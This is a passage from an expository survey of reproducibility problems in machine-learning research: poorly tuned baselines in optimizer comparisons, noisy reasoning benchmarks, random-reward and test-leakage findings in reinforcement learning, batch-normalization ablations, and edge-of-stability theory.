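Researchers were finding weak baselines through re-runs long before Muon. In *On the State of the Art of Evaluation in Neural Language Models*, Melis, Dyer and Blunsom (2018) gave several language models the same automatic tuning. The LSTM, a design from the 1990s, beat newer designs that had supposedly overtaken it. Musgrave, Belongie and Lim (2020) ran a similar comparison in *A Metric Learning Reality Check*. Metric learning trains a network to place similar images close together, and papers had claimed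 large advances in it for years. Under equal conditions, the advances were marginal at best. They had looked larger partly because some researchers had given their own method a better network than the baseline or tuned it on the test data.

Narang and colleagues (2021), in *Do Transformer Modifications Transfer Across Implementations and Applications?*, tested dozens of published changes to the transformer in one codebase. Most made no meaningful difference. The variants whose success Shazeer, a co-author of the study, had credited to divine benevolence were among the exceptions. The re-run confirmed that those variants help, but it didn't show why.

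The problem persists in recent work. LoRA reduces the resources needed to fine-tune a large model by training small added matrices and leaving the original weights unchanged. *Learning Rate Matters* (2026) compared ten LoRA methods with a proper search over learning rates and found that plain LoRA often matched or beat the variants meant to improve on it. The problem also occurs outside language models. According to *Selecting Language Models for Social Science* (2026), McGreivy and Hakim found in 2024 that 60 of 76 papers claiming to solve differential equations faster with machine learning had understated how well ordinary numerical methods perform.

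### Eleven optimizers with equal tuning

In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025), Kaiyue Wen and three colleagues at Stanford compared AdamW with ten alternatives: NAdamW, Mars, Cautious, Lion, Adam-mini, Sophia, Muon, Scion, Kron and Soap. The last four treat each layer's weights as a matrix, and the others work weight by weight. They trained models with 130 million, 300 million, 520 million and 1.2 billion weights on one to eight times the "Chinchilla" amount of text, a common rule of thumb of about 20 tokens per weight.

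The tuning had three phases:

1. For each optimizer, the team changed one hyperparameter at a time and kept the new value if it lowered the loss by more than 0.003. They went on until no change helped, and repeated the search for six combinations of model size and data.
2. Some hyperparameters had a best value that moved as the model or the data grew. The team retuned only those, for six larger combinations. AdamW had four of them, including the learning rate and weight decay. Muon had one, the learning rate.
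3. A full search at 1.2 billion weights would have cost too much, so the team fitted a formula to the best values from the first 12 combinations and extrapolated. They checked the formula with one full search at that size, and the extrapolated settings came within 0.003 of the best loss. The check covered only AdamW.

They measured speedup in training tokens. If Muon reaches a given loss after 10 billion tokens and AdamW would need 13 billion, the speedup is 1.3.

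| Optimizer | Claimed speedup | Measured, up to 520 million weights | Measured, 1.2 billion weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muon | 2 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Soap | 1.4 | about 1.3 | about 1.1 |
| Mars | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Cautious | 2 | under 1.2 on average | not tested |
| Sophia | 2 | none of any significance | not tested |

No optimizer exceeded 1.4 in any setting. At 1.2 billion weights, the advantage also did not appear in the models' test scores. With the most training data, the model trained with Muon averaged 67.0% on ten standard tests, and the one trained with AdamW averaged 67.2%.

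Poorly tuned baselines seem to account for most of the missing speedup. Many of the original papers had copied their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe. Wen's team doubled that recipe's speed on a model with 100 million weights by tuning only the learning rate. An optimizer could therefore have been twice as fast as the copied baseline and still no faster than well-tuned AdamW. Soap's inventors were among the few who had tuned AdamW separately, and their claim of a 1.4-times speedup was the closest to what the re-run found. Sophia's inventors had also tuned AdamW's learning rate, but their code did not fully shuffle the training text, which made AdamW's best learning rate much lower.

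Giving every optimizer the same settings doesn't make a comparison fair. Lion did best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so any shared value puts at least one of them at a disadvantage.

The timing of the comparison also matters. Experimenters normally lower the learning rate towards the end of training, and as they do, the loss curves of different optimizers can cross, sometimes more than once. Because an optimizer that leads halfway through may finish behind, Wen's team compared only finished runs.

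Small differences are easy to over-interpret. In the post *AdamW or Muon?*, the independent researcher lucaslingle reports a loss of 2.516 for AdamW and 2.514 for Muon at 1.2 billion weights, and calls the margin nontrivial. But the 0.002 difference is smaller than the 0.003 that Wen's team required before changing a setting, and lucaslingle mentions no repeated runs.

### Why careful re-runs disagree

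Semenov, Pagliardini and Jaggi (2025), in *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining*, trained 2,900 models at about the same time as Wen's team and ranked the optimizers differently. On a model with 720 million weights, AdEMAMix and MARS performed much better than the other optimizers, including Muon. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower running average of gradients to Adam. Wen's team hadn't tested AdEMAMix, so the two sets of results directly conflict over MARS.

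Wen's team suspected that batch size was the main reason. Gradients from small batches are noisy, and MARS is designed to reduce noise. Semenov and colleagues had done most of their tuning with batches of at most 131,000 tokens, while Wen's team used at least 400,000. But this doesn't fit Semenov and colleagues' results well. MARS did poorly in their runs with the smallest batches, improved as the batches grew, and was near the top at 720 million weights with batches of a million tokens. For those larger runs, Wen's team also pointed to the learning rate, which seems a more likely reason. They had found that rates of 0.004 to 0.008 were best, while Semenov and colleagues had used 0.001 to 0.002. Repeating the larger runs with the higher rates would test this.

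Semenov and colleagues also found that Muon did much better with weight decay on all its weights than in its original form, which applied none to the hidden layers. Qi and colleagues trained without weight decay, which is another reason for caution about their result.

The claim that Muon's speedup fades with size is also in dispute. Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, measured a speedup of about 1.4× throughout the range from 190 million to 1.4 billion weights. They attribute the difference to how the settings are adjusted as a model gets wider. They found that the best value of η · λ, the fraction of each weight that weight decay removes at each step, is inversely proportional to the model's width. AdamW's best learning rate η falls with width, so the fraction falls even if λ stays fixed.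 Muon's best learning rate stays about the same, so the experimenter has to lower λ. Wen's team had treated λ as a setting that did not need retuning for Muon.

Mistakes like this have large effects because a language model's loss falls slowly as computing power increases. Qiu and colleagues cite an estimate that loss is proportional to computing power raised to −0.05, at the low end of what researchers have found. At that rate, 40% more computing power lowers the loss by only about 2%, so a slightly wrong setting can wipe out the whole advantage of a better optimizer.

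A follow-up to the original study, *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (Wen, Dang and colleagues, 2026), also points to weight decay. It replaced weight decay with Hyperball, which holds the overall size of each weight matrix constant. At 1.2 billion weights, Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster than AdamW with ordinary weight decay, compared with about 10% for Muon alone. Some of that gain may come from Hyperball itself, since AdamW improves with it as well. In the contest that counts training steps, adding Hyperball cut AdamW's total from 5,625 to 4,875, while Muon's stayed at 3,325. The figure of 1.1 was a sound measurement of Muon with one recipe, but Muon could probably do better.

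All these speedups are measured in data or arithmetic, but someone paying for computers cares about time. *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) compared the two optimizers on small models with equal running time. AdamW did better on language and Muon on images. Muon's own calculations took up more than half of the training time, compared with 0.7% extra arithmetic in Jordan's example. The experiments used the standard code on a single chip, so they are weak evidence about large training runs. Muon was also more sensitive to tuning. Choosing one setting at random instead of the best one worsened a measure of performance over the whole run by 13.7% with Muon and 7.5% with AdamW.

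None of the equal-tuning studies went beyond 1.4 billion weights. Wen's team extrapolated from 16 runs that Muon would end up slightly behind AdamW at 7 billion. But *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) reports that Muon reached a lower loss than AdamW in models of 30 and 72 billion weights, only some of which are active for any one token. This held even with batches two or three times as large. These comparisons were not re-runs with equal tuning, which would be extremely expensive at that size. They make the extrapolation look doubtful, though they don't show how much of the lead a better-tuned AdamW would recover.

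### Small benchmarks and reinforcement learning

In 2025 many papers reported that reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model for correct answers, had improved small models at mathematical reasoning. A popular benchmark was AIME'24, a set of 30 competition problems, so one more correct answer raises the score by 3.3 percentage points. Language models choose their words partly at random, so the same trained model's score varies from run to run.

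In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues tested nine models 20 times each without retraining them. They reported standard deviations in the scores of 5 to 15 points, though the largest in their main table for AIME'24 is 8.9. Moving one model to a different computing cluster changed its score by up to 8 points. Adjusting the temperature, which controls how random the word choice is, changed scores by up to 15 points. Another model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

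They then tested published RL models under standard conditions, ten times each. These five all have 1.5 billion weights, and AIME'25 is the following year's competition:

| Model | AIME'24 | AIME'25 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill (before RL) | 28.7 ± 4.8 | 22.3 ± 5.2 |
| Open-RS1 | 28.9 ± 6.0 | 21.3 ± 4.2 |
| STILL-3 | 34.7 ± 5.5 | 24.0 ± 6.4 |
| FastCuRL | 36.3 ± 4.3 | 27.0 ± 3.7 |
| DeepScaleR | 37.0 ± 6.6 | 30.3 ± 4.3 |

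The 10–15% gains reported for the Open-RS models vanished in re-runs under equal conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues judged that only DeepScaleR had improved robustly across benchmarks. Even so, the best of 20 tests of the starting model, without further training, would score about 37.7% on AIME'24, slightly more than DeepScaleR's average.

Their verdict may be a little harsh on some of the other models. The ± figures describe single tests, and an average of ten tests is about three times more precise. On that basis, STILL-3's 6-point lead on AIME'24 is 2.6 times its standard error, which would normally count as significant. Its lead on AIME'25 is 1.7 points, well within the noise. More repetitions give a better estimate of how a model does on these 30 problems, but not of how it would do on 30 others.

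RL did help models that had not already learned to reason from worked solutions. One method, Oat-Zero, raised a 7-billion-weight model from 64.3% to 79.4% on a 500-problem test. The developer's instruction-tuned version of the same model scored 82.9%.

In 2025, Chandak, Goel and Prabhu looked at seven popular RL papers and found that most had understated the starting model's score. Common causes were a poor choice of temperature, a limit on answer length, and a scoring program that did not recognize correct answers in an unexpected format. In several cases the starting model, when measured properly, scored higher than the model after RL. They compared published scores rather than re-running the experiments, and their study isn't fully independent of the previous one, since Prabhu worked on both.

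Answer format alone can greatly change a model's score. In Li (2026), *Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?*, one untrained model scored 10.7% on GSM8K when the scoring program required an exact format and 62.9% when it didn't. Training that taught the model only the format could look like a gain of about 50 points.

A re-run traced another set of gains to software bugs. The standard recipe for a reasoning model is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate worked solutions, followed by RL. Several papers had reported that mixing the two stages works better. In *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026) found two bugs in the programs that had produced the supervised baseline. Training programs often split a batch into pieces to save memory and then add up the gradients. In one setting of DeepSpeed, a widely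 used library, only the gradient from the first piece reached the optimizer. The other bug gave every piece the same weight regardless of length. If one piece has 100 tokens with a loss of 2 and another has 900 with a loss of 1, the true average per token is 1.1, but the program would calculate 1.5.

Fixing both bugs raised the baseline from 48.3% to 54.0%, and the DeepSpeed bug accounted for most of the difference. The mixed methods ran on other software, so that bug had lowered only the baseline's score. The baseline for SRFT, one of the mixed methods, had a different problem. Its learning rate was a tenth of the one used in the other studies. Better settings cut SRFT's lead over supervised fine-tuning from 7.6 points to 2.1.

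With the fixes, the standard recipe averaged 57.0% on math, against 53.2% for SRFT, the best of the mixed methods. It is less certain that the standard recipe is better, because Limozin and colleagues re-ran only two of the five mixed methods, once each, and took the scores of the other three, including SRFT, from the original papers. SRFT was still ahead on tests outside math.

RL methods and their relatives now come in so many versions that some will look good by chance. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide, describes every named variant of GRPO, a popular method, as the original with one or two parts swapped. Li tested a similar family, DPO, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The test compared the original with 19 variants on a model of 1.5 billion weights, with five seeds each. Even if none of the 19 were better than the original, there would be a 62% chance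 of at least one passing the usual 5% significance test, assuming independent tests. Li therefore set a much stricter threshold, and no variant passed it, including the best, which scored 4.1 points above the original.

That evidence is weaker than it sounds, because five seeds are too few to rule out modest gains under such a strict test, and a bug had made some of the repeated runs exact copies of each other. Li also used one learning rate for everything, which may have put some variants at a disadvantage, as shared settings do with optimizers. The ranking also changed with model size. A variant called SimPO was the worst of five methods at 1.5 billion weights, with 38.7% on GSM8K, but the best at 7 billion, with 85.8%, partly because it had become very good at putting its answers in the required format.

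## Controlled experiments: finding which part of a method does the work

Re-running an experiment can show that a gain is real, but to find out which part of the method produces it, researchers change one thing and hold the rest fixed. The simplest such experiment is an ablation, which removes or replaces a part. A more targeted experiment keeps the method and disables only the mechanism that is supposed to make it work. Tests of this kind cast doubt on the accepted explanation of batch normalization and on the most obvious explanation of why reinforcement learning improves math scores. Researchers still disagree about what should replace each explanation.

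### How an ablation works, and how it misleads

Suppose a new recipe adds two changes to a baseline. It lowers the learning rate towards the end of training, and it averages the weights from the last few hundred steps. Both smooth out the jitter that noisy gradients leave in the final weights, so either might do the job alone. These scores are invented:

| | No averaging | Averaging |
|---|---|---|
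| Constant learning rate | 70 | 75 |
| Falling learning rate | 75 | 75 |

The usual ablation starts from the full recipe and removes one part at a time. If a recipe with two added parts scores 75, and still scores 75 after either one is removed, the ablation suggests that neither part matters, even though removing both lowers the score to 70. Adding one part at a time to the baseline would instead suggest that each contributes 5 points, or 10 in all, although the full recipe gains only 5. Removing one part at a time can also overstate each part's contribution when the two work only in combination. If the baseline and both one-part versions scored 70, removing either part would lose the whole gain, so each would look responsible for all of it.

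Testing all four combinations avoids both mistakes, but the number of combinations doubles with each added part, so a recipe with ten parts has 1,024. Measuring how two parts interact also takes more runs than comparing two methods, because the calculation combines four noisy averages instead of two. When scores vary by 5 points between seeds, detecting a 5-point interaction takes about 32 runs of each of the four combinations, while detecting a 5-point gain of one method over another takes about 16 runs of each method.

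Tuning can distort these experiments too. If a part makes high learning rates safe, and the experimenter removes it but keeps the high rate, training may fail. The part will then look essential, even if a lower rate would have recovered most of the score.

In *Position*, Diaz-Rodriguez (2026) proposes judging papers by the patterns their ideas predict, and makes a different complaint, that many ablations report an effect without a hypothesis or a control that should have no effect. This leaves later researchers little to build on or contradict.

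### Batch normalization

Ioffe and Szegedy (2015), in *Batch Normalization*, introduced a layer that rescales the numbers passing through a network. It works on one unit at a time, a unit being one of the numbers that a layer outputs. For each value y that the unit produces on a batch of examples, the layer computes

ŷ = (y − μ) / √(σ² + ε)

z = γ · ŷ + β

where μ and σ² are the mean and variance of the unit's values over the batch, and ε is a tiny constant, as in Adam. Training adjusts γ and β along with the other weights, so the network can still choose the scale and center of z.

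Suppose a unit outputs 10, 10, 14 and 14 on a batch of four examples. The mean is 12 and the standard deviation is 2, so the normalized output ŷ is −1, −1, 1 and 1. Now suppose an update to the earlier layers doubles all four outputs and adds 5. The unit now outputs 25, 25, 33 and 33, but ŷ does not change.

Each layer of a neural network learns from the outputs of the layers before it, which keep changing as those layers learn. Ioffe and Szegedy called this internal covariate shift and argued that it slows training by requiring low learning rates and carefully chosen starting weights. They expected batch normalization to reduce it. With batch normalization, a leading image classifier reached the same accuracy in 14 times fewer training steps.

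Researchers adopted the layer almost everywhere, and most also accepted the explanation. Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues found little concrete evidence for the explanation, so they tested it in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained three versions of a standard image network on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs: one plain, one with batch normalization, and one with batch normalization followed by random noise. The noise shifted and rescaled each unit's values, and its distribution changed at every training step, so the next layer never received stable inputs.

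The noisy network trained about as well as the one with ordinary batch normalization and much better than the plain one, even though its inputs were less stable than the plain network's. If batch normalization works by keeping inputs stable, the noise should have cancelled the benefit.

Santurkar and colleagues also tested a broader definition of the shift. They compared each layer's gradient before and after updating all the layers below it, to measure how much those updates changed what the layer had to learn. If batch normalization helped by reducing this shift, the two gradients should have been closer together in normalized networks. Those networks had as much shift as the plain ones, or more. In a 25-layer network with no nonlinear steps, the plain version had almost no shift. The normalized version trained far better, even though its two gradients were nearly unrelated.

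The same noise stopped the plain network from training, which fits their conclusion less well. Shifting inputs can evidently do harm, and the normalized network may have trained despite them because each normalization layer undid some of the noise from the one before. Or the plain network's values may have been smaller, which would make the same noise relatively larger. The experiment is strong evidence that stable inputs are not why batch normalization speeds up ordinary training, but it doesn't rule out that batch normalization protects a network from larger shifts than ordinary training produces.

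Santurkar and colleagues' own explanation was that batch normalization makes the loss smoother. A gradient describes the slope only at the current weights, and a smoother loss keeps it accurate over a longer step. In the earlier example with one weight, the loss (w − 3)² allowed learning rates up to 1. Halving the curvature, to ½(w − 3)², would allow rates up to 2. They measured how much the gradient changed along the direction of a step. Early in training, it changed close to 100 times as much in the plain network as in the normalized one.

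They also proved a bound on how steeply the loss changes with a layer's outputs. If G is the length of that gradient without batch normalization, then with it the squared length is at most

(γ² / σ²) · (G² − a − b)

where a and b are never negative. If γ equals σ, the gradient cannot get longer. But if γ is 1 and σ is 0.5, the first factor is 4, and the bound permits a longer gradient than before. *The Modern Mathematics of Deep Learning* is accordingly more cautious. That 2021 survey says that the layer can considerably reduce the gradient in certain situations, for instance when γ is smaller than σ. The proof also compares two networks with the same weights at a single moment, whereas actual training takes them to different weights.

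Further evidence came from other ways of normalizing, such as dividing by the average absolute value or the largest value instead of the standard deviation. These methods made the inputs less stable than in a plain network, but they trained about as well as batch normalization and smoothed the loss to a similar degree. This counts against the covariate shift explanation. The evidence for smoothness is only a correlation: the methods that trained well also had smoother losses. Santurkar and colleagues did not run the matching test for smoothness, which would keep batch normalization, make the loss rough again by some other means, and check whether training slowed down.

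Later work has narrowed the smoothness account. *Graphs for deep learning representations* (2020) describes a version for residual networks, which have connections that let signals skip layers. In this account, batch normalization makes the network rely on its shorter paths early in training and give little weight to most of its layers, which makes the loss smoother. In very deep networks without skip connections, batch normalization can make the gradients explode at the start of training, which is hard to reconcile with smoothing as a general rule. Researchers still don't agree on why batch normalization works, though engineers have used it successfully for more than a decade.

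### Random rewards that raised math scores

In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) used wrong rewards in reinforcement learning on math problems to test whether the training works by rewarding correct answers. This explanation had seemed not to need testing, since rewarding correct answers should produce more of them.

They used GRPO, in which the model writes a group of answers to each question and each answer gets a reward r of 1 or 0. GRPO turns the rewards into advantages:

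A = (r − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. If one of four answers is correct, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58.

The main model was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, an open model from Alibaba that many researchers in this area use. It scored 49.4% on MATH-500 before training. Only the reward varied between runs.

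| Reward | Which answers receive it | Gain on MATH-500 (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ground truth | Correct ones | 29.1 |
| Majority vote | Ones that match the most common of 64 earlier attempts | 27.1 |
| Incorrect | Ones that match a common wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Random | Any, with a probability of 50% | 21.4 |
| Format | Any that put an answer in a box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from real ones. They are also the cleanest test in the table, because they carry no information about the answer. Shao and colleagues point out that many of the incorrect labels were close to the right answer, so rewarding them could still encourage mostly sound reasoning. Changing the probability of a random reward from 50% to 70%, 30% or even 0.1% led to similar gains. At 0% the score did not change, as expected, since every advantage is then zero.

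Other models behaved differently. Qwen2.5-7B, a general-purpose model in the same family, improved clearly with every reward except the random one. OLMo2-7B, from the Allen Institute for AI, improved significantly only with ground truth. Meta's Llama3.1-8B-Instruct started at 36.8% and lost 6.4 points with random rewards. Shao and colleagues then tested all these model families with two published methods that need few or no correct answers. Both methods worked well on Qwen models and often failed on the others.

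The proposed explanation is that training mostly strengthened Qwen2.5-Math-7B's existing tendency to write code in its answers, a useful habit that Llama and OLMo2-7B lacked. Before any reinforcement learning, 65% of Qwen's answers to MATH-500 contained Python code. The model couldn't run the code, so it generated the supposed output as well. Answers with code were right 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for answers without it. Training with the spurious rewards raised the share with code to about 90% or more. Averaged over the different rewards, 58% of the total gain came from problems on which the model had switched from words to code.

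They tested this by changing the habit directly. Forcing each answer to begin with a sentence announcing the use of Python raised the Qwen model's score by 15.0 points without any training, and lowered the Llama model's by 21.6. In another experiment, they gave the spurious rewards only to answers that contained no Python. The gain from format rewards disappeared, as expected if code was the cause. The gain from incorrect rewards persisted on MATH-500 but shrank on harder tests. The code habit therefore explains only some of the gain, and Shao and colleagues had presented it as a case study, not a full explanation.

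It's also unclear why random rewards should strengthen a habit, since they are just as likely to discourage it. Shao and colleagues pointed to clipping, a feature of GRPO that limits how far an update can move a token's probability, usually to within 20% of its old value. Once the probability has risen by more than that, rewards for the token stop counting but penalties still count, so random rewards push it back down on average. If it has fallen by more than 20%, they push it back up. A token with a probability of 0.5 can hit either limit, at 0.4 or 0.6, but a token at 0.9 can hit only the lower one, at 0.72, because the upper one would be 1.08 and a probability can't exceed 1. Random rewards therefore tend to favor tokens that were already likely.

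When Shao and colleagues turned clipping off, in three different ways, random rewards gave no reliable gain. Individual runs varied widely, and some improved by chance. They left the exact mechanism to future work in the first version of the paper, but made clipping the main explanation in a February 2026 revision.

### Leaked test problems

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, suspected that Qwen had already seen the test problems, because MATH-500 is public and Qwen's training text came from the web. They gave each model the first 60% of every problem and let it continue. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the rest word for word in 54.6% of cases, and gave the correct answer to 53.6% of these incomplete problems. The figures for Llama3.1-8B were 3.8% and 2.4%. On LiveMathBench, a newer set of problems, neither model completed any of the problems.

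Putting these figures beside the gains that Shao and colleagues measured supports the suspicion:

| Test | Problems completed word for word by Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Gain with random rewards (points) |
|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 54.6% | 21.4 |
| AIME 2024 | 20.0% | 10.2 |
| AIME 2025 | 0% | between −0.4 and 4.5 |

The last entry is a range covering all the rewards other than ground truth. The pattern suggests that leakage may have affected the results, but the tests differ in other ways too, since the two AIME tests are much smaller and harder than MATH-500.

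Wu and colleagues also built a test that could not have leaked into the model's pretraining data. They used a program to generate arithmetic expressions with 5 or 10 steps, then trained the model on 700 of them and tested it on 300 others. Correct rewards improved the results steadily. Random rewards made training unstable and produced at most a small gain on the 5-step problems, which faded on the 10-step ones. Rewarding only wrong answers quickly ruined the model's performance.

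This is good evidence that random rewards do not teach arithmetic, but weaker evidence that leakage explains the gains on MATH-500. Long sums also differ from competition problems in other ways, so a habit that helps with one may not help with the other. New problems in the style of MATH-500 would be a better comparison. LiveMathBench comes closer to that, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (Yan, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports only a marginal gain on it. The model improved on the same questions whether the rewards were correct, incorrect or random, which suggests that it had learned how to lay out its answers.

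Some of the gain may not have been real. The Qwen base model scored worse when the evaluation put each question in the official chat format, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent improvement only brought the model back to its score without that format. *Spurious Rewards* was one of the seven papers that Chandak and colleagues had checked for understated starting scores.

Yan and colleagues then looked for the memorized answers inside the network. After training with spurious rewards, the Qwen model assigned higher probability to the correct answers of MATH-500 problems, but lower probability to the text overall. In Llama and OLMo, both probabilities fell. Copying the internal values of certain middle layers from the trained Qwen model into the original one recovered much of the gain. Strengthening or weakening selected neurons in those layers raised or lowered the score on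 problems the researchers considered leaked.

Their method of identifying leaked problems is a weak point, though, because it partly assumes what they set out to show. They counted a problem as leaked if the model got it wrong before training and right afterwards. They also treated a test called MinervaMath as leaked because scores on it rose sharply. Yet when Wu and colleagues gave Qwen2.5-Math-7B the first 60% of each MinervaMath problem, it correctly completed only 0.37% of them. Either that experiment misses some kinds of leakage, or something besides leakage raised the score.

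In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025, published at a conference in 2026) argue that neither clipping nor leakage is enough to explain why random rewards can improve scores. In their runs with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, random rewards often helped without clipping, and scores sometimes fell with it. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and they calculated that the part of the training signal it changes is about 17 times smaller than the rest. This calculation doesn't rule out clipping as the cause, because the larger part averages out to zero under random rewards, and a small push that always favors the same tokens could add up over hundreds of steps. The training runs are better evidence, but they conflict with those of Shao and colleagues, and both groups saw large differences between runs.

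Chen and colleagues argued against leakage as the explanation by showing that random rewards also improved a Llama model trained on the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. Without clipping, the model's accuracy on MATH-500 rose from 65.6% to 76.6% within 100 steps. A smaller Qwen-Math model that had probably seen the test did not improve in the same way. However, the Llama result is not clear evidence against leakage, because Chen and colleagues also reported signs of leakage on MATH-500 in both the original Llama model and the stronger reasoning model.

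They suggest instead that stronger models benefit more because random rewards misdirect less credit. If 12 of 16 answers are correct, true rewards would give the correct ones a combined credit of 12 × (1 − 12/16) = 3, before dividing by the standard deviation. Random rewards would give them 3 less on average, or zero, and the same formulas give an average of zero for a model at any level of skill. The argument may explain why strong models train more steadily, but it doesn't show where the improvement comes from.

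Some of these explanations are closer to each other than the titles suggest. Wu and colleagues agree with Shao and colleagues that clipping favors likely tokens. They disagree mainly about whether those tokens contain memorized answers or useful habits, and they could easily contain both. Even the basic finding is in some doubt. Chen and colleagues cite experiments by Oertell and colleagues in which random rewards did not consistently improve reasoning and sometimes made it worse.

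### What a surviving gain can refute

Adding noise after batch normalization, training with random rewards, and testing Kaon (the version of Muon with random singular values) all follow the same experimental design. The researcher keeps the method, disrupts the supposed cause, and checks whether the gain remains. If it does, that cause was not necessary for the gain in that setting. The researcher can conclude this without knowing the true mechanism, so the design is useful for testing explanations that people accept mainly because they sound right.

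A cause that isn't necessary may still have a large effect, just as either change to the invented recipe could produce all 5 points alone. Random rewards helped Qwen on MATH-500, but real rewards probably did something more. With ground-truth rewards, the share of answers containing code rose at first and then fell, while the model got better at solving problems in words. Real rewards also had a clear advantage on AIME 2025 and were the only ones that worked reliably on the generated arithmetic. The conclusion also depends on the setting. A researcher who tested only Qwen2.5-Math-7B might have decided that the accuracy of the rewards hardly matters, but would have decided that it is essential after testing only OLMo2-7B.

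When removing part of a method makes a gain disappear, the result is harder to interpret, because the removal often damages something else too. Clipping also prevents oversized updates. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the Llama model trained without clipping collapsed at around step 150, when its gradients exploded. So when Shao and colleagues turned clipping off and lost the gain, clipping may have been its source, or the gain may have disappeared because training became too unstable.

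Refuting one explanation does little to establish another, because many others usually fit the same results. Smoother losses, more Python and more probable answers all accompanied higher performance, but each could be the cause, one of several causes or a side effect. Testing a new explanation requires disrupting the proposed cause and measuring the effect on performance. Shao and colleagues did this for the code habit and found that it explained only part of the improvement. Such a test is difficult to design for smoothness, because almost any change that makes the loss rougher also changes the network or the optimizer in other ways.

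The design can also measure how much of a gain depends on the supposed cause. The 2026 conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends using spurious rewards as a routine control. *TR-ICRL* (2026) did so for a method that puts rewards into the prompt as messages, without changing the model's weights, so that the model can revise its answer. On Qwen2.5-7B, spurious messages led to lower accuracy than the method's usual messages, but higher accuracy than the plain baseline. Some of the improvement apparently came from the chance to try again, but researchers who compared the method only with the baseline would have credited all of it to the rewards.

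## Mathematical theory: what it explains and what it predicts

The experiments on batch normalization gave good reason to reject one explanation but couldn't establish another. A mathematical theory can be more useful, because researchers can calculate what it implies for a new case and then test it. That has happened a few times in deep learning, but more often experimenters notice something and theorists then work out why it happens.

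### The largest stable step

The classical result concerns gradient descent on a simple bowl. Take one weight x and the loss ½Sx², where S is the curvature. The gradient is Sx, so each step gives

x ← x − ηSx = (1 − ηS) · x

The error shrinks only if 1 − ηS lies between −1 and 1, so the learning rate η must be below 2/S. For a curvature of 10, the limit is 0.2. At a learning rate of 0.19, each step multiplies the error by −0.9, so the weight jumps back and forth across the bowl and lands a little closer to the minimum each time. At 0.21, the factor is −1.1. After 50 steps, an initial error of 1 shrinks to 0.005 at the lower rate and grows to 117 at the higher one. The earlier example, (w − 3)², has a curvature of 2, so its limit was 1.

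With more weights, the curvature depends on the direction. If it is 10 in one direction and 0.1 in another, the steep direction still keeps the learning rate below 0.2, and at 0.19 the error in the shallow direction shrinks by only 2% per step. The largest curvature, called the sharpness, therefore limits the learning rate for every direction.

A bowl-shaped function approximates a neural network's loss near any given point, though the loss as a whole is not bowl-shaped. Textbook analyses therefore assumed that training works because the sharpness stays below 2/η throughout.

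### The edge of stability

In 2021, Jeremy Cohen and several colleagues measured the sharpness of real networks during training and found that it doesn't stay below the limit. They used full-batch gradient descent, which computes each gradient over all the data, so sampling added no noise. In three kinds of network trained on CIFAR-10, the sharpness climbed to about 2/η and then hovered there. When they changed the learning rate, the plateau moved to the new value of 2/η. The loss often rose for short stretches but kept falling over the long run. They called this regime the edge of stability.

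*Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows* (Cohen, Damian and colleagues, 2024) follows one training run of a transformer that classifies images. The learning rate is 0.01, so the limit on the sharpness is 200. The sharpness reached 200 after about 2,900 steps. The weights then began to oscillate along the sharpest direction, the oscillations grew, and the loss went up. The sharpness then dropped below 200 and the oscillations died down, even though training should have diverged. Similar episodes continued for the rest of the run.

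The textbook theory predicted the threshold correctly, and it also predicted that oscillations would begin there. It was wrong about what would happen next.

The finding also complicates the idea that batch normalization works by making the loss smoother. Two networks that reach the edge of stability at the same learning rate end up with about the same sharpness, whatever their design. A measurement of smoothness can therefore reflect the learning rate and the stage of training as well as the network's design. Santurkar and colleagues saw the largest difference in smoothness early in training, when the design is more likely to be the cause.

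### Why the sharpness comes back down

The textbook analysis treats the curvature as fixed. In a network the curvature changes as the weights move, and a loss with two weights is enough to show why this matters:

L = ½ · y · x² − 0.1 · y

The curvature in the x direction is y. The last term makes the loss fall as y grows, which represents the tendency of sharpness to rise in real training. With a learning rate of 0.2, each step adds 0.02 − 0.1x² to y and multiplies x by 1 − 0.2y, so x is stable as long as y is below 10.

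| Curvature y | Oscillation x | Factor applied to x | Change in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10.5 | 0.1 | −1.1 | +0.019 |
| 10.5 | 1 | −1.1 | −0.08 |
| 9.5 | 1 | −0.9 | −0.08 |
| 9.5 | 0.1 | −0.9 | +0.019 |

When the curvature is above the limit, the oscillation grows until it is large enough to push the curvature down. Once the curvature falls below the limit, the oscillation shrinks until the curvature can rise again. Alex Damian and colleagues showed in 2023 that this also happens for losses in general. They added the third-order term, which describes how the curvature changes, to the usual approximation of the loss.

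### Central flows

Following every swing of these oscillations is difficult, so Cohen and colleagues calculated the average path instead. With one unstable direction, the argument goes like this:

1. Split the weights into a smooth path and an oscillation of size x along the sharpest direction. The sign of x flips at every step.
2. Write the gradient as a sum of three parts. They are the gradient on the smooth path, ∇L; a part proportional to x, which drives the oscillation; and ½x²∇S, where ∇S is the direction in which the sharpness rises fastest.
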